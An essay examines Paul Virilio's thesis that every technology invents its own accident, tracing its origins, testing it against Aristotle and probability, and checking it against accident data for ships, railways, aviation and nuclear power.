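# The integral accident and the idea that every technology invents its own catastrophe

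## Paul Virilio and his study of speed

The French theorist Paul Virilio (1932–2018) told the political scientist James Der Derian in a 1997 interview that "to invent the ship is to invent the shipwreck." He made variations of this remark many times, and it underlies two claims. The first is that every technology has its own accident, which could not happen before the technology existed, as trains could not derail before there were railways. Virilio also held that technologies that carry signals worldwide at the speed of light, such as live television, computer networks and electronic markets, make possible a worldwide accident that would strike everyone, or nearly everyone, at once. This second claim sounds close to a prophecy, and it is far from obvious that it can be derived from the first, which sounds close to a truism.

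Virilio trained as a maker of stained glass, taught architecture, and wrote more than twenty books, mostly short, on war, cities and the media. He was not an engineer or a historian of accidents, and he never wrote a treatise on why technologies fail, so his life is a better guide than usual to where the idea of the integral accident came from.

### Nantes, the bunkers and the Church

Virilio came to the port of Nantes in 1939 as a child evacuee, as Armitage recounts in *Beyond Postmodernism* (2000). The next year he heard that the Germans were in Orléans, and soon afterwards he heard them in the street. He told Der Derian that the interval was ten minutes, but Orléans is some 300 kilometres away, so the army can't have covered the distance in that time. In a later version, which Armitage quotes in *Remembering Paul Virilio*, the news came in the morning and the trucks at noon. Both times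 he drew the lesson that a city could now fall within hours, whereas the French remembered a war in which armies had faced each other for years.

Then the Allied air raids began. Virilio told Vice that he was ten in 1942 and had to understand that his neighbours were his enemies and the people bombing him were his friends. His family lay down in the fields during raids instead of sheltering in the cellars, because they had heard people screaming as they drowned there after the water pipes burst. He told Der Derian that to a child a city is like the Alps, something eternal, and that a single bombardment razed it. "War was my university," he added. He said that everything in his thinking had proceeded from the war. The drownings seem to fit his thesis, since a shelter and a water supply together killed people, though he did not make that connection himself.

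In 1958 Virilio began to study the Atlantic Wall, the roughly 15,000 bunkers that the Germans had built along the French coast against an Allied landing. Bunkers may have held his interest partly because their form is determined entirely by the attack they are built to withstand. The study became an exhibition and a book, *Bunker Archeology* (1975). In 1963 he and the architect Claude Parent founded a group and a review, Architecture Principe, and they built a church at Nevers that looks like a bunker. After the protests of May 1968, the students of the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris chose him as a professor, and he taught there until 1998. In the obituary *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, the semiotician Paolo Fabbri called him an urbanist first and foremost.

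He also converted to Catholicism in 1950, in the company of worker-priests, clergy who took ordinary jobs. His faith matters to his idea of the accident. He told the artist Louise Wilson, in *Cyberwar, God And Television* (1994), that the Incarnation had brought him to Christianity and that the body was the basis of all his work. So he tends to judge a machine by what it does to people who have bodies and live in particular places. His faith also explains his odd demand, in the Der Derian interview, that people become atheists of technology. He thought that modern people had killed the God of the Bible and invented a machine-god to replace him. He did not mean that they should give up machines. His model was Jacob, who believes in God and still wrestles with the angel.

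### Dromology

Virilio used the name dromology, from the Greek *dromos*, a race or racecourse, for the study of speed as a force in politics, war and society. He set it out in *Speed and Politics* (1977). Its basic idea is that those who move faster tend to dominate slower people, so a history of power has to include a history of vehicles, roads and signals.

Virilio's main case is the fortified city. According to the account Armitage summarises, the walled city of the feudal period was a stationary war machine that was almost impossible to take, and its walls also let the authorities regulate how crowds moved. Weapons that were faster and easier to transport then made the walls vulnerable. Sieges gave way to a war of movement, and the city lost both its protection and its control over its population. Virilio explained the transition from feudalism to capitalism by changes in military movement,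 whereas Marx had explained it by changes in the economy. Virilio wanted the study of speed to accompany the study of wealth, not replace it.

This explanation of the end of feudalism surely leaves a great deal out. But the thesis about accidents depends on much less of dromology. It requires only that speed affects what can go wrong, how far the damage reaches and how long people have to respond. A person can accept this and still think Marx was right about the feudal lords.

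Virilio also distinguished relative from absolute speed. He told Der Derian that he had begun with the speed of bodies and cavalry, moved on to the railway and aviation, and ended with electromagnetic waves. A train's speed is relative because a faster train could always overtake it, while the speed of light, which would circle the equator about seven times in a second, is an absolute limit. Virilio considered reaching this limit a historical event. Once signals travel at the speed of light, messages cannot be sent any faster, although more and more of life can still move onto the channels that carry them.

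### Three revolutions and real time

Virilio divided modern technology into three revolutions, which he described to Der Derian. The revolution of transport equips a territory with railways, highways, airports and cables. The railway is the clearest example. It moves people and heavy goods between places, and each crash happens in one place. The revolution of transmission, which Virilio associated with Marconi and Edison, came at almost the same time. Its typical products are radio and television, which send signals without moving people.

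The third revolution is transplantation. Engineers shrink their devices until they fit inside a person, and technology starts to equip the body as it once equipped the land. Virilio's examples were the cardiac pacemaker, which already existed, and the additional memory, still hypothetical, that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had proposed. In 1997 Virilio thought this revolution was about to begin. It plays little part in the argument about accidents, which depends on the shift from transport to transmission.

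That step gives Virilio his idea of real time, by which he means transmission with no delay that a person would notice. Computer engineers use the term more narrowly, for systems that must respond before a deadline. Its opposite, for Virilio, is deferred time. His standard example is writing, since a reader always comes to the page later than the writer. A live broadcast removes that delay. Virilio told Wilson that the Gulf War of 1991 was extremely local in space and global in time. The fighting took place in a small region, and viewers everywhere watched it as it happened.

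Distance used to cause delay, which gave people time to think or get out of the way. In *The Threat of the First Global Civil War* (2004), a conversation with the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove, Virilio argued that people now live in global time instead of local time, and that the loss of distance is in a way the loss of politics. The most natural reading is that politics consists of deliberation, which takes time, and instant communication leaves none. That can't be true of all instant communication, since people on a telephone call don't have to decide anything before hanging up. It is more plausible where a fast signal also requires a fast reply, as in missile defence or securities trading.

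### When he said it

In *Pure War* (1983), a book of conversations with the critic Sylvère Lotringer, Virilio says that every technology "produces, provokes, programs a specific accident". The publisher's description of *Pure War, New Edition* dates the remarks to 1982. Both dates are earlier than 1986, the year in which writers on Virilio often begin their accounts of the idea.

Virilio published the first of his two texts called "The Museum of Accidents" in the magazine *Art Press* in April 1986, soon after a new science museum had opened at La Villette in Paris and less than three months after the space shuttle Challenger had exploded. He lists shipwrecks, derailments, air crashes, pile-ups, electrocutions and the hazards of the chemical and nuclear industries, and calls for a museum that would exhibit such failures. He does not mention the worldwide accident in this article.

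In October 1987 stock markets crashed around the world. By the time of the Der Derian interview, Virilio was using the crash, which he blamed on program trading (computers placing orders automatically), to illustrate a general accident. He said in the interview that accidents are local with old technologies and global with information technologies, but he admitted that the analogy with the crash was "not sufficient". The order of the dates suggests that the second claim came later than the first and that the crash helped to prompt it, though the claim's absence from one short article is weak evidence.

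In interviews from the 1990s, Virilio used the word "accident" for several things. When he talked to Wilson in October 1994, the "big accident" was the day when virtual reality becomes more powerful than actual reality. This is a change in how people perceive the world rather than a breakdown, so evidence about shipwrecks or market crashes has no obvious bearing on it. His claim about technology is clearer in *Politics of the Very Worst*, his conversations with the journalist Philippe Petit, where he discusses the accident of each invention and the global accident together.

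English readers met these works late and sometimes out of order, so the dates are worth having in one place.

| Work | First published | In English | Bearing on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Speed and Politics* | 1977 | 1986 | Founds dromology |
| *Pure War* | 1983 | 1983 | Each technology has its specific accident |
| *Politics of the Very Worst* | 1996 | 1999 | Sets the local accident beside the global one |
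| *The Information Bomb* | 1998 | 2000 | Computer networks as a danger on the scale of the atomic bomb |
| *Unknown Quantity* | 2002 | 2003 | Exhibition catalogue on the accident |
| *The Original Accident* | 2005 | 2007 | The book-length statement |
| *The Administration of Fear* | 2010 | 2012 | Panic that spreads at once |
| *The Great Accelerator* | 2010 | 2012 | Speed and the financial crisis |

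French lists of Virilio's books can also mislead. The one at the front of *La bombe informatique* (1998) gives the dates of new editions for *The Aesthetics of Disappearance* (1989) and *L'insécurité du territoire* (1993). Armitage dates the two books to 1980 and 1976.

Virilio's second text called "The Museum of Accidents" comes from the catalogue *Unknown Quantity* and is easily confused with the first. His view had broadened by the time he wrote it, and he warns of an "integral accident on a planetary scale". The text, which an online journal reprinted in 2006, opens with the charge that a society which privileges real time also privileges the accident. This later text is the one to cite for the global accident.

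Virilio's late books extend the idea to finance and emotion. In *Virilio's Parting Song*, Karatzogianni and Robinson set out the argument of *The Administration of Fear* that markets depend on confidence, which takes time to build, and that a sufficiently fast capitalism no longer leaves that time. Crashes follow, while banks grow too large for anyone to rescue. Live media also let people everywhere share the same panic at the same moment, which Virilio called the synchronisation of emotion. An economist could examine the financial mechanism he describes, but his claim about emotion is harder to test because he offers no measure of how closely people's fears coincide.

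### How he writes

Virilio told Wilson, "I always write with images," and he considered philosophy a part of literature. He told Lotringer that he worked by "breaks and absences," stopping in the middle of one line of thought and moving to another. He preferred leaving ideas implicit to explaining them.

In the 1986 article, Virilio jokes that the Challenger accident was less the explosion than the fact that the shuttle had ever left the ground. His serious point is that a successful launch should have surprised people more than a failed one, because the shuttle combined very different technologies and its makers had, he thought, absurdly underestimated the risk. But he gives no failure rate or engineering detail, and he doesn't consider how the earlier shuttle flights had come home safely. He then spends pages on the museum that ought to exist, and says only in the last line that it already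 exists, as television. He told Wilson that he had meant readers to imagine a building until then.

Admirers like Virilio's tone, which Frieze's *How Philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) Spoke to an Age of Acceleration* describes as a balance between melancholia and fascination. Kellner (2000), however, objects in *Virilio, War, and Technology* that Virilio never theorises technology in a sustained way and is excessively negative about it. The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont were harsher in *Intellectual Impostures*, first published in French in 1997. They accused him of confusing velocity with acceleration and of presenting social commentary in terms of a relativity theory he did not understand. These criticisms damage his work on speed more than his thesis about accidents, which doesn't depend on relativity, only on signals arriving faster than people can react.

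Armitage defends Virilio differently. He treats Virilio's writings as ethical and emotional responses to technological culture, and doubts that there is much to gain from asking whether they are true. This seems to concede too much. Virilio said that his work was "catastrophic, not catastrophist", and in the conversations with Petit he asked for a rational anticipation of the global accident and denied that it had anything to do with the Apocalypse. In asking for that, he was making a claim about what can happen, which may be right or wrong.

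Virilio did not set out his arguments as numbered premises. The step-by-step arguments below are reconstructions. They combine sentences from different decades in an order he did not give them, and add steps where he skipped them. If an added step is false, a defender of Virilio may be able to find a better one.

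## What it means to say that inventing the ship invents the shipwreck

Virilio took the terms of his first claim from Aristotle, who distinguished a substance, which is what a thing is, from its accidents, which merely belong to it or happen to it. A man is an animal by nature and pale by accident. "Accident" in this sense does not imply damage. When Aristotle defines the word in *Metaphysics*, his first example is a man who digs a hole for a plant and finds treasure.

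### Substance and accident

Aristotle gave the word "accident" two senses. In the first, an accident is something that is true of a thing neither necessarily nor usually. Examples are finding treasure while digging a hole for a plant, and arriving in Aegina because a storm blew you off course. Aristotle says the storm caused the arrival, not anything in the traveller's nature. In the second sense, an accident is a property that a thing has because of what it is, but that isn't part of its definition. The angles of a triangle must add up to two right angles, for example, but the definition of a triangle doesn't include this.

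A ship's liability to sink is like the sum of a triangle's angles. It isn't part of the definition of a ship, but it follows from what a ship is, because a heavy hull floats only as long as it keeps the water out. A particular wreck is more like the voyage to Aegina, because it also requires a storm, a rock or a mistake at the helm. Virilio used the word "accident" for both the permanent liability and the rare event, and he often moved from the liability to the event without saying so.

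Aristotle also held that there is no science of the accidental. A science deals with what happens always or for the most part, since nobody could teach anything else. In his example, a doctor can teach that honey-water usually helps a patient with a fever, but a cold day at the height of summer follows no such rule. He still argued that some accidents must exist, because otherwise everything would happen of necessity, though no particular accident has to happen.

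Virilio wanted to overturn this scheme, and he did so in at least three incompatible ways. In *Pure War*, he says that the two are being inverted, with the accident becoming necessary and the substance contingent. A few sentences later he counts the accident as part of the substance, together with the object itself. In the 1986 article on the museum of accidents, he calls instead for an awareness of the "symmetry" between the two. An inversion or a symmetry is hard to believe in, since a ship can exist without ever being wrecked, but there can be no wreck without a ship. Including the accident in the substance is much easier to defend, because it commits Virilio only to saying that a full account of what a ship is should mention that it can sink.

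In the same article, Virilio rejects Aristotle's dictum that there is no science of accidents, arguing that simulators now let engineers study failures in advance. This doesn't quite refute Aristotle. A simulator shows what happens, always or for the most part, once an engine has failed under given conditions, and Aristotle allowed knowledge of that kind. Insurers have a better reply. They can't predict a single wreck, but the number of wrecks in a large fleet may be fairly regular from year to year, and people can study and teach a rate. Aristotle sorted events into those that happen always, usually and seldom, and had no category for rare events with a stable frequency.

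Virilio credits Aristotle with another idea in his foreword to *Unknown Quantity*, that "the accident reveals the substance." Aristotle did think that knowing a thing's properties helps people know its nature, but his example was again the triangle, whose properties follow from its nature. People learn nothing about the man who dug up the treasure from the treasure itself. By the same reasoning, a wreck reveals something about the ship only to the extent that the ship's construction helped cause it.

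### What the slogan can mean

Taken literally, the remark about the ship means only that nobody could be shipwrecked before there were ships. In that sense, whoever built the first house invented the house fire. Virilio called the point obvious, and told Dumoucel in the Vice interview *Paul Virilio* that having to repeat it showed how far the propaganda of progress had alienated people. A truism can still be a useful reminder. In *Open Sky* (1997), Virilio warns against forgetting the shipwreck in the invention of the ship, and asks people to examine the hidden face of new technologies before it shows itself. The historian of technology Zachary Loeb quotes the passage in Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck*.

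He goes further when he says that every technology programs a specific accident, and when he says in 1986 that each period of technological development brings "its share of specialized accidents". Both statements mean that every technology adds a new way to fail. That could be false, because a new device might fail only in ways that older devices already have.

Elsewhere Virilio seems to mean that the failure will actually occur. He wanted his museum to exhibit what is "unusual and yet inevitable", and he told Dumoucel that "you can't innovate without creating some damage." In his obituary of Virilio, Fabbri likewise calls the accident the inevitable outcome of making anything technical. Loeb reads Virilio as a milder fatalist, who accepts that some planes will crash but doesn't hold that every plane is destined to. Loeb's reading is surely fairer, but "some planes will crash" is still a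 prediction, and the truism doesn't support it.

Other passages suggest that the accident grows with the power of the technology. *Pure War* ends its list of inventions and accidents with the highway and the plane, and the highway's accident is a collision of three hundred cars in five minutes. The foreword runs from the Titanic to Chernobyl. Physics supports part of this. The energy of a moving body rises with the square of its speed, so the Jaguar that Virilio said he had once driven at over 200 kilometres an hour carried more than four times the energy it would have had at 100, and a crash would have had to absorb all of it. But Virilio concluded from that drive that people take more risks the faster they go. This concerns how likely a crash is, and a technology could have larger accidents while having fewer of them. Statistics would be needed to show whether accidents have grown.

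Finally, Virilio thought that the failure shows what the technology is. He told Der Derian that the accident is "diagnostic of technology" and that he learned much more about technology from a ship that sinks than from one that floats. In the foreword he supports this with the notebooks of the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that people stop noticing an instrument they use regularly until something goes wrong. Valéry also described an accident as the appearance of a quality that another quality had masked. The Titanic fits this description well. Its size and comfort were obvious, but few passengers would have asked how high its watertight walls reached. The walls were too low, and water spilled over them from one compartment into the next.

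The best defence of this idea comes from the 1986 article, where Virilio asks museums to show "proof by failure" as well as success. One sinking refutes the claim that a ship is unsinkable, which a thousand safe crossings can't prove. But the sinking shows only that one belief about the ship was false. The crossings show what the ship can do, which is also part of what it is. In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, Kellner argues that Virilio's concentration on war leads him to a one-sided view of technology, and the objection applies here. Virilio observes in the 1986 article that the logic of war requires the accident, because weapons exist to produce disasters. Someone who starts from weapons is more likely to look for the truth about a machine in the destruction it causes than someone who starts from ferries.

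### The argument, with its objections

The truism alone does not lead to the stronger claims, but Virilio's remarks supply most of the steps needed to reach them. These steps can be ordered as follows.

1. A new technology lets people do something they could not do before. This is nearly true by definition, although some inventions only let people do an old thing more cheaply, such as making the same nail for half the price.
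2. The properties that make the technology useful also make it dangerous. A train is useful because it is heavy and fast, and a derailment kills people for the same reason. The premise works best for devices that store or carry a lot of energy. It is much weaker for a pencil.
3. So each technology has a failure that could not happen before. This doesn't follow if the danger is an old one. An iron knife slips and cuts its user just as a flint knife did. An invention can also remove a danger, so the total number of ways to come to grief need not rise.
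4. Given enough use, the failure will happen. This is true only if the chance of failure stays high enough for long enough.
5. So whoever invents the technology also invents the failure. "Invents" normally implies design, and shipbuilders design hulls so that they won't sink. Aristotle would add that the storm also deserves some of the blame.

Virilio has a partial answer to the last objection. In the foreword he describes invention as "a way of seeing, of grasping accidents as signs", which is closer to discovering than to designing. People can discover the shipwreck by building ships. They can also be responsible for a danger they did not design if they knew about it and put others at risk. "Makes possible" would still be more accurate than "invents".

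### From possible to inevitable

The fourth step needs mathematics that Virilio never gives. Suppose that each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in a crash, and that one flight has no effect on the next. The chance that a single flight ends safely is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* flights all end safely is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one crash is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

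If *p* is 1 in 10 million and there are 10 million flights, the chance of at least one crash is about 63 percent. The average number of crashes is one, but that average includes cases with two or more crashes, which balance the 37 percent with none. After 50 million flights, the chance exceeds 99 percent. For any constant *p* above zero, however small, it approaches 100 percent as the number of flights grows.

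This is the strongest argument that the accident is inevitable, but it applies to the fleet as a whole. Each passenger still faces a risk of 1 in 10 million per flight. The argument also depends heavily on *p* staying the same, and engineers work to reduce *p*.

Suppose instead that *p* halves after every million flights. The first million flights contribute an expected 0.1 crashes, the next million 0.05, then 0.025, and so on. Even if the flights go on forever, the total never exceeds 0.2. The chance that there is ever a crash is then about 18 percent, so the accident probably never happens. In general, let *pᵢ* be the chance of an accident on use number *i*, given that there has been none before. If no single use is certain to fail, the chance of never having an accident is above zero exactly when the sum of all the *pᵢ* is finite.

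A slower improvement is not enough to prevent this. Suppose the chance of a crash per flight is 1 in 10 million during the first million flights, half the initial chance during the second million, a third of it during the third million, and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so a crash eventually becomes certain. But it would take roughly 12 billion flights for the chance of a crash to reach 63 percent, compared with 10 million at a constant rate. Most technologies would be obsolete by then. An accident can therefore be mathematically inevitable and still be unlikely to happen while anyone is using the machine.

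Virilio knew that accident rates fall. *Speed and Violence*, by Featherstone, quotes him saying in *Politics of the Very Worst* that technologies develop only through the analysis and surpassing of their accidents. He says that railway engineers meeting in Brussels in 1880 invented the block system, which keeps two trains from occupying the same stretch of track, and that the sinking of the Titanic led to the SOS signal. Both inventions are older than he says. British railways were using block signalling decades before 1880, and an international conference adopted SOS in 1906, six years before the Titanic sank. The disaster did lead to other reforms, such as a continuous radio watch on passenger ships, so his general point holds. But it also counts against him, because a technology that surpasses its accidents doesn't have a constant *p*.

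Salomon's *Au musée des désastres*, a reply to the exhibition that Virilio organised in Paris in 2002, argues that technological risks are not inevitable, because past catastrophes teach people to be vigilant and to prevent the next one. That lesson often requires at least one catastrophe, as a follower of Virilio might answer, but not always. In his later text on the museum, Virilio himself mentions that some car companies carry out more than 400 crash tests a year. Engineers learn from these tests, as they do from simulators and near misses, without anyone being killed.

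Still, *p* may not always fall fast enough. Parts wear out, and crews who have never seen a failure grow careless, which Virilio called the danger of habit. People may also use a safer machine to go faster. Whether a given accident is inevitable depends on facts about the technology and its users that the slogan leaves out. The sociologist Charles Perrow based his argument for inevitability on how the parts of a complex system interact.

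### Failures, side effects, misuse and attacks

The calculation also assumes that the harm is a failure. Virilio's lists of accidents include several other things, which differ in whether the device works and whether anyone wants the result.

| Kind of harm | Does the device work as its makers intended? | Does anyone intend the harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | No | No | A boiler bursts at its normal pressure |
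| Side effect | Yes | No | A coal stove heats a room and dirties the air outside |
| Misuse | Yes, until someone exceeds its limits | No | An owner overloads a ferry |
| Attack | Usually | Yes | Hijackers fly an airliner into a tower |

The probability formula fits failures reasonably well. It doesn't fit side effects, because a stove that dirties the air does so every time it is used, and the harm adds up. It also fits attacks badly, because attackers choose their moment and look for new methods when the old ones stop working, whereas engine failures don't adapt to the improvements airlines make.

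Virilio distinguished between a failure and an attack, but not consistently. He told Dumoucel that a gun is a weapon by function, whereas a bottle that someone uses to kill is a weapon by destination. The airliners of 11 September 2001 were weapons by destination, and they remained planes even after killing thousands of people. In the foreword to *Unknown Quantity*, he accuses the hijackers of creating a "fatal confusion" between the attack and the accident. Yet earlier in the interview with Dumoucel, he had called 11 September an accident himself. He may have meant only that it was sudden, but in that sense "accident" no longer distinguishes mechanical failure from deliberate killing.

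Weapons cause a further difficulty. Destruction is a shell's function, so its specific accident would be failing to explode or bursting in the gun. If Virilio counts the destruction as the accident, then a weapon's accident is its purpose, and the claim that technologies have a hidden negative side doesn't apply to weapons, because their purpose isn't hidden.

### Four hard cases

Spectacles hardly seem to have a specific accident. A lens can break and injure the eye, or a wearer who mislays them can fall down the stairs. Virilio could accept this, since he wrote in 1986 that to acquire a tool is to open one's door to hazards "slight or major". But if an injury as small as a scratched eyelid confirms the thesis, it gives nobody a reason to fear a new technology. It doesn't distinguish inventions with slight hazards from those with major ones, which is what people would most want to know.

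A contaminated vaccine is a much better case for him. In April 1955, soon after the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, Cutter Laboratories of California sold batches in which the formaldehyde treatment had left some of the virus alive. The batches paralysed around 200 people and killed about ten. The danger came directly from the principle of the vaccine, which is to inject people with killed poliovirus. The incident also showed that the killing process was less reliable than its makers had believed, which earlier success had hidden. But the authorities suspended vaccination, tightened the rules for production and testing, and resumed. No second incident on that scale followed, as one would expect if *p* had fallen sharply. A museum of accidents would exhibit the people paralysed by the Cutter vaccine, but it would have no obvious place for the more than 20,000 people whom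 polio paralysed in the United States in 1952, before there was a vaccine.

Chlorofluorocarbons are harder to classify. Chemists working for General Motors developed these gases around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. The new gases were not poisonous and did not burn, because they hardly reacted with anything. This useful property also made them dangerous, because it let them survive long enough in the air to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight broke them up and released chlorine. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that this chlorine would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

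Spray cans released chlorofluorocarbons every time they worked, so the damage to the ozone layer was a side effect of billions of normal uses. If a specific accident has to be a failure, the worst harm these gases caused falls outside the thesis. Virilio would probably have included it, because he told Dumoucel that the environment was the scene of an "accident of substances". In that case, "accident" covers any serious harm from a technology, sudden or slow. This broad meaning has some use, because engineers who looked only for breakdowns would have missed the ozone damage, but it makes the thesis very hard to refute.

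The Titanic carried too few lifeboats for the people on board, and after it sank in 1912, reformers demanded boats for everyone. The Eastland, an excursion steamer on the Great Lakes, took on extra boats and rafts in early July 1915. On 24 July, with about 2,500 people aboard, it rolled onto its side while still tied up in the Chicago River, and 844 of them died. The transport historian George Hilton later argued that the added lifesaving equipment finally made the ship capsize.

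When a ship leans, the water pushes up harder on the lower side, which turns the ship upright again as long as its centre of gravity is low enough. Lifeboats on the upper decks raise the centre of gravity and weaken this effect, and passengers crowding the same decks weaken it further. But many other ships carried more lifeboats after 1912 and stayed upright, and the Eastland had a record of instability going back more than a decade, so the lifeboats were at most the last of several causes.

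Even so, the case confirms part of what Virilio believed. A safety device is itself a technology, and the remedy for one accident may contribute to another. Featherstone sees such a cycle in Virilio's theory, in which each invention responds to an earlier accident and leads to a later one. He also asks whether a crash that drives technical progress still counts as accidental. It does in the ordinary sense, because nobody on the Eastland intended the disaster. Later accidents in the cycle can also do less harm than earlier ones, and a remedy that causes one death but prevents a hundred is still a very good remedy.

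### Accident, catastrophe and what counts as one technology

These cases suggest that "accident" and "catastrophe" mean different things, although writers on Virilio often use them interchangeably. Phillips (2020), in *The Museum of Light and the Epoch of Disappearance*, describes Aristotle's accidents as processes that cause endless destruction, but Aristotle's own examples include a cook who makes a dish to give pleasure and finds that it is also wholesome. Virilio kept some of this broader meaning. He wanted the museum to include strokes of luck, and he told Dumoucel that love at first sight was a happy accident and that he had studied accidents, not disasters. He also said that to invent the plane is to invent the breakdown as well as the crash, since volcanic ash can ground an entire fleet. A grounded plane kills nobody, so the thesis that every technology has its accident can be true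 even if the thesis that every technology has its catastrophe is false. Spectacles, for example, can break without causing a catastrophe.

The phrase "every technology" raises a last difficulty, because Virilio was careless about which invention caused which accident. *Pure War* attributes derailments to the steam engine and the locomotive, but horse-drawn wagons were coming off rails long before anyone built a locomotive. The foreword attributes the air crash to the supersonic plane, but planes had been crashing for decades before supersonic flight.

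Whether a technology has its own accident depends on how finely one divides technologies. If the steamship and the sailing ship are a single technology, the bursting boiler is a new accident of an old invention, but if they are two, sinking is not specific to either. The Cutter incident counts as the first of its kind if it is described as a failure to kill poliovirus with formaldehyde. It can also be described as one more case of contaminated medicine, like the diphtheria treatment containing tetanus that killed 13 children in St. Louis in 1901. A defender of the thesis can always find a new accident by describing the technology narrowly enough.

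One way to avoid counting an accident as new merely by definition is to describe the failure without naming the technology, then ask whether it could have happened earlier. A car crash, for example, becomes a collision between two vehicles, which was already possible with carts. A derailment passes the test because it couldn't have happened before there were rails. Electrocution only partly passes, since lightning has always killed people by sending a current through them, but electrical technology made similar deaths possible indoors and in clear weather.

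Virilio's thesis can survive this test if it is weakened slightly. Many technologies make possible a failure that could not occur before, and others make an old failure common in places where it used to be rare. This weaker claim allows for exceptions, but it is true of ships, railways and electric light. Designers can also use it to look for the failures that a new technology might make possible or more common.

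### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is much older than Virilio. In the 20s BC, the Roman poet Propertius mourned Paetus, a young man who drowned at sea. He told shipbuilders that they were making causes of death, and complained that the land had not been enough for fate, so people had added the waves.

In his later text on the museum, Virilio cites a modern predecessor, Gaston Rageot, who wrote in 1928 that with speed "man has invented new types of accident" and that the motorist's fate had become pure chance. Virilio extended the point from speed to technology in general. The foreword to *Unknown Quantity* uses the historian Marc Bloch in a similar way. Bloch had named speed as the feature that most distinguished contemporary civilisation from earlier ones, and Virilio added the accident as its consequence.

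Another of his citations is doubtful. He liked to say that time is the accident of accidents, and he attributed the saying to Aristotle and, in the later text, specifically to the *Physics*. Historians of philosophy usually trace it to Epicurus, whose view the later Greek writer Sextus Empiricus reports. There it means that time belongs to events such as motion and rest, which themselves belong to bodies, and it has nothing to do with crashes. Phillips, who is sympathetic to Virilio, grants that the role of the accidental is neither historically new nor philosophically original, and locates the novelty in Virilio's account of the screens that are replacing windows in the modern city.

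## Whether accidents grow with technology

Some of Virilio's remarks suggest that accidents grow with the power of technology. If so, the records of the last century should show it, because ships, trains, planes and power stations all became much more powerful. People who have studied the records disagree. In *Accidentology*, Matthewman (2012) argues for a sociology of accidents partly because he believes that they are increasing in scale, frequency and severity. Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, finds that flying has become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s. In MIT News' *Study*, he compares this with Moore's Law, the observation that chips' computing power doubles roughly every 18 months. Both could be right, because Matthewman's claim is about accidents in general and Barnett's is about the safety of flying.

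### Three measures

The rate per use is the chance that one flight, one voyage or one unit of electricity kills someone. The yearly total is that rate multiplied by the amount of use, so it can rise while each use becomes safer. The size of the worst single accident doesn't have to rise or fall with either of them. Cars kill about 1.2 million people a year, more than any other means of transport, but rarely more than a few dozen at once.

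The worst event on record is also hard to use as evidence, because the record can only stay the same or rise over time. Even if ships had stayed as dangerous as they were in 1850, the worst wreck since then would probably be worse than the worst wreck of the 1850s, because there have been more wrecks.

Matthewman's evidence consists mostly of totals. He cites the risk researcher Wolfgang Kröger for almost half a million deaths, 2.5 billion people affected and losses of $690 billion. Numbers that high surely include floods, droughts and earthquakes, which are poor evidence about machines. He also reports that accidents caused 6.2 percent of the world's deaths in 2002 and 6.4 percent in 2008. But Judith Green, another of his sources, points out that accidents become a more prominent cause of death when deaths from other causes fall.

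### Ships, trains and planes

In its 2025 shipping review, the insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost worldwide in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. The world's fleet grew over that period, so the loss rate per ship fell even further than the total.

The death toll in the worst shipping accident had little to do with the power of the ship. In December 1987, the Philippine ferry Doña Paz collided with an oil tanker, and the fire probably killed more than 4,000 people, though nobody knows the exact number because the passenger list was incomplete. About 1,500 people died on the Titanic, which was more than ten times the ferry's size. Overcrowding and the tanker's cargo made the Doña Paz disaster so much larger.

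Railways are harder for Virilio to explain. In the year to June 1907, American regulators counted 610 passengers killed, about one for every 45 million passenger-miles. Japan's high-speed network, the Shinkansen, opened in 1964 and has carried billions of people without a passenger dying in a derailment or collision. A train at 300 kilometres an hour has nine times the kinetic energy it would have at 100. But France's worst railway crash was in 1917, when an overloaded troop train with too few working brakes ran away down an Alpine slope, killing more than 400 soldiers. Designers gave the later, faster trains automatic speed control and separate tracks with no level crossings.

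Yearly totals have fallen too. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, counted roughly 840 deaths in railway accidents in 2023, down from more than 1,200 in 2010. Most of the victims were trespassing or crossing the tracks.

Aviation has the best long-run data. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra count passenger deaths per boarding, reasoning that passengers want to know their risk of dying on a flight. They include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

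| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The rate fell by a factor of 39. Airlines carried roughly eight times as many passengers a year in the last period as in the first, so yearly deaths fell only by a factor of about five. As long as the rate halves every decade and traffic less than doubles in that time, the expected future deaths add up to a finite number, as in the earlier example of a halving risk. Barnett himself says that progress is never assured, so the halving may not continue.

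A few crashes account for most of the deaths, so a single crash can worsen a year's figures without showing that the trend has turned. In the two safer groups of countries that Barnett and Reig Torra distinguish, 153 passengers died in 2018–2022, and 123 of them were on a single China Eastern flight. In June 2025 an Air India airliner crashed on take-off from Ahmedabad and killed 229 passengers, more than had died in both groups of countries in those five years.

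The worst aviation accident is still the collision of two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife in March 1977, which killed 583 people. Airlines have since flown planes that can seat more than 800, so a worse accident is possible. None has happened in almost half a century, even though the number of flights has multiplied. Aviation therefore fits only a cautious version of Virilio's claim, that a more powerful technology raises the limit on how bad an accident can be.

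### Nuclear power and the heavy tail

Nuclear power is a much better case for him. Its average record is good, but its worst accidents are enormous.

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares the deaths that different energy sources would cause in a hypothetical European town that uses a terawatt-hour of electricity a year. If the town used only coal, about 25 people would die prematurely every year, most of them from air pollution. Gas would cause three deaths a year, and nuclear power would cause one every 33 years. The result doesn't depend on a low estimate of Chernobyl's toll, since Our World in Data elsewhere counts 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl, 574 from Fukushima and the deaths of uranium miners, and still puts nuclear power's death rate 99.7 percent below coal's.

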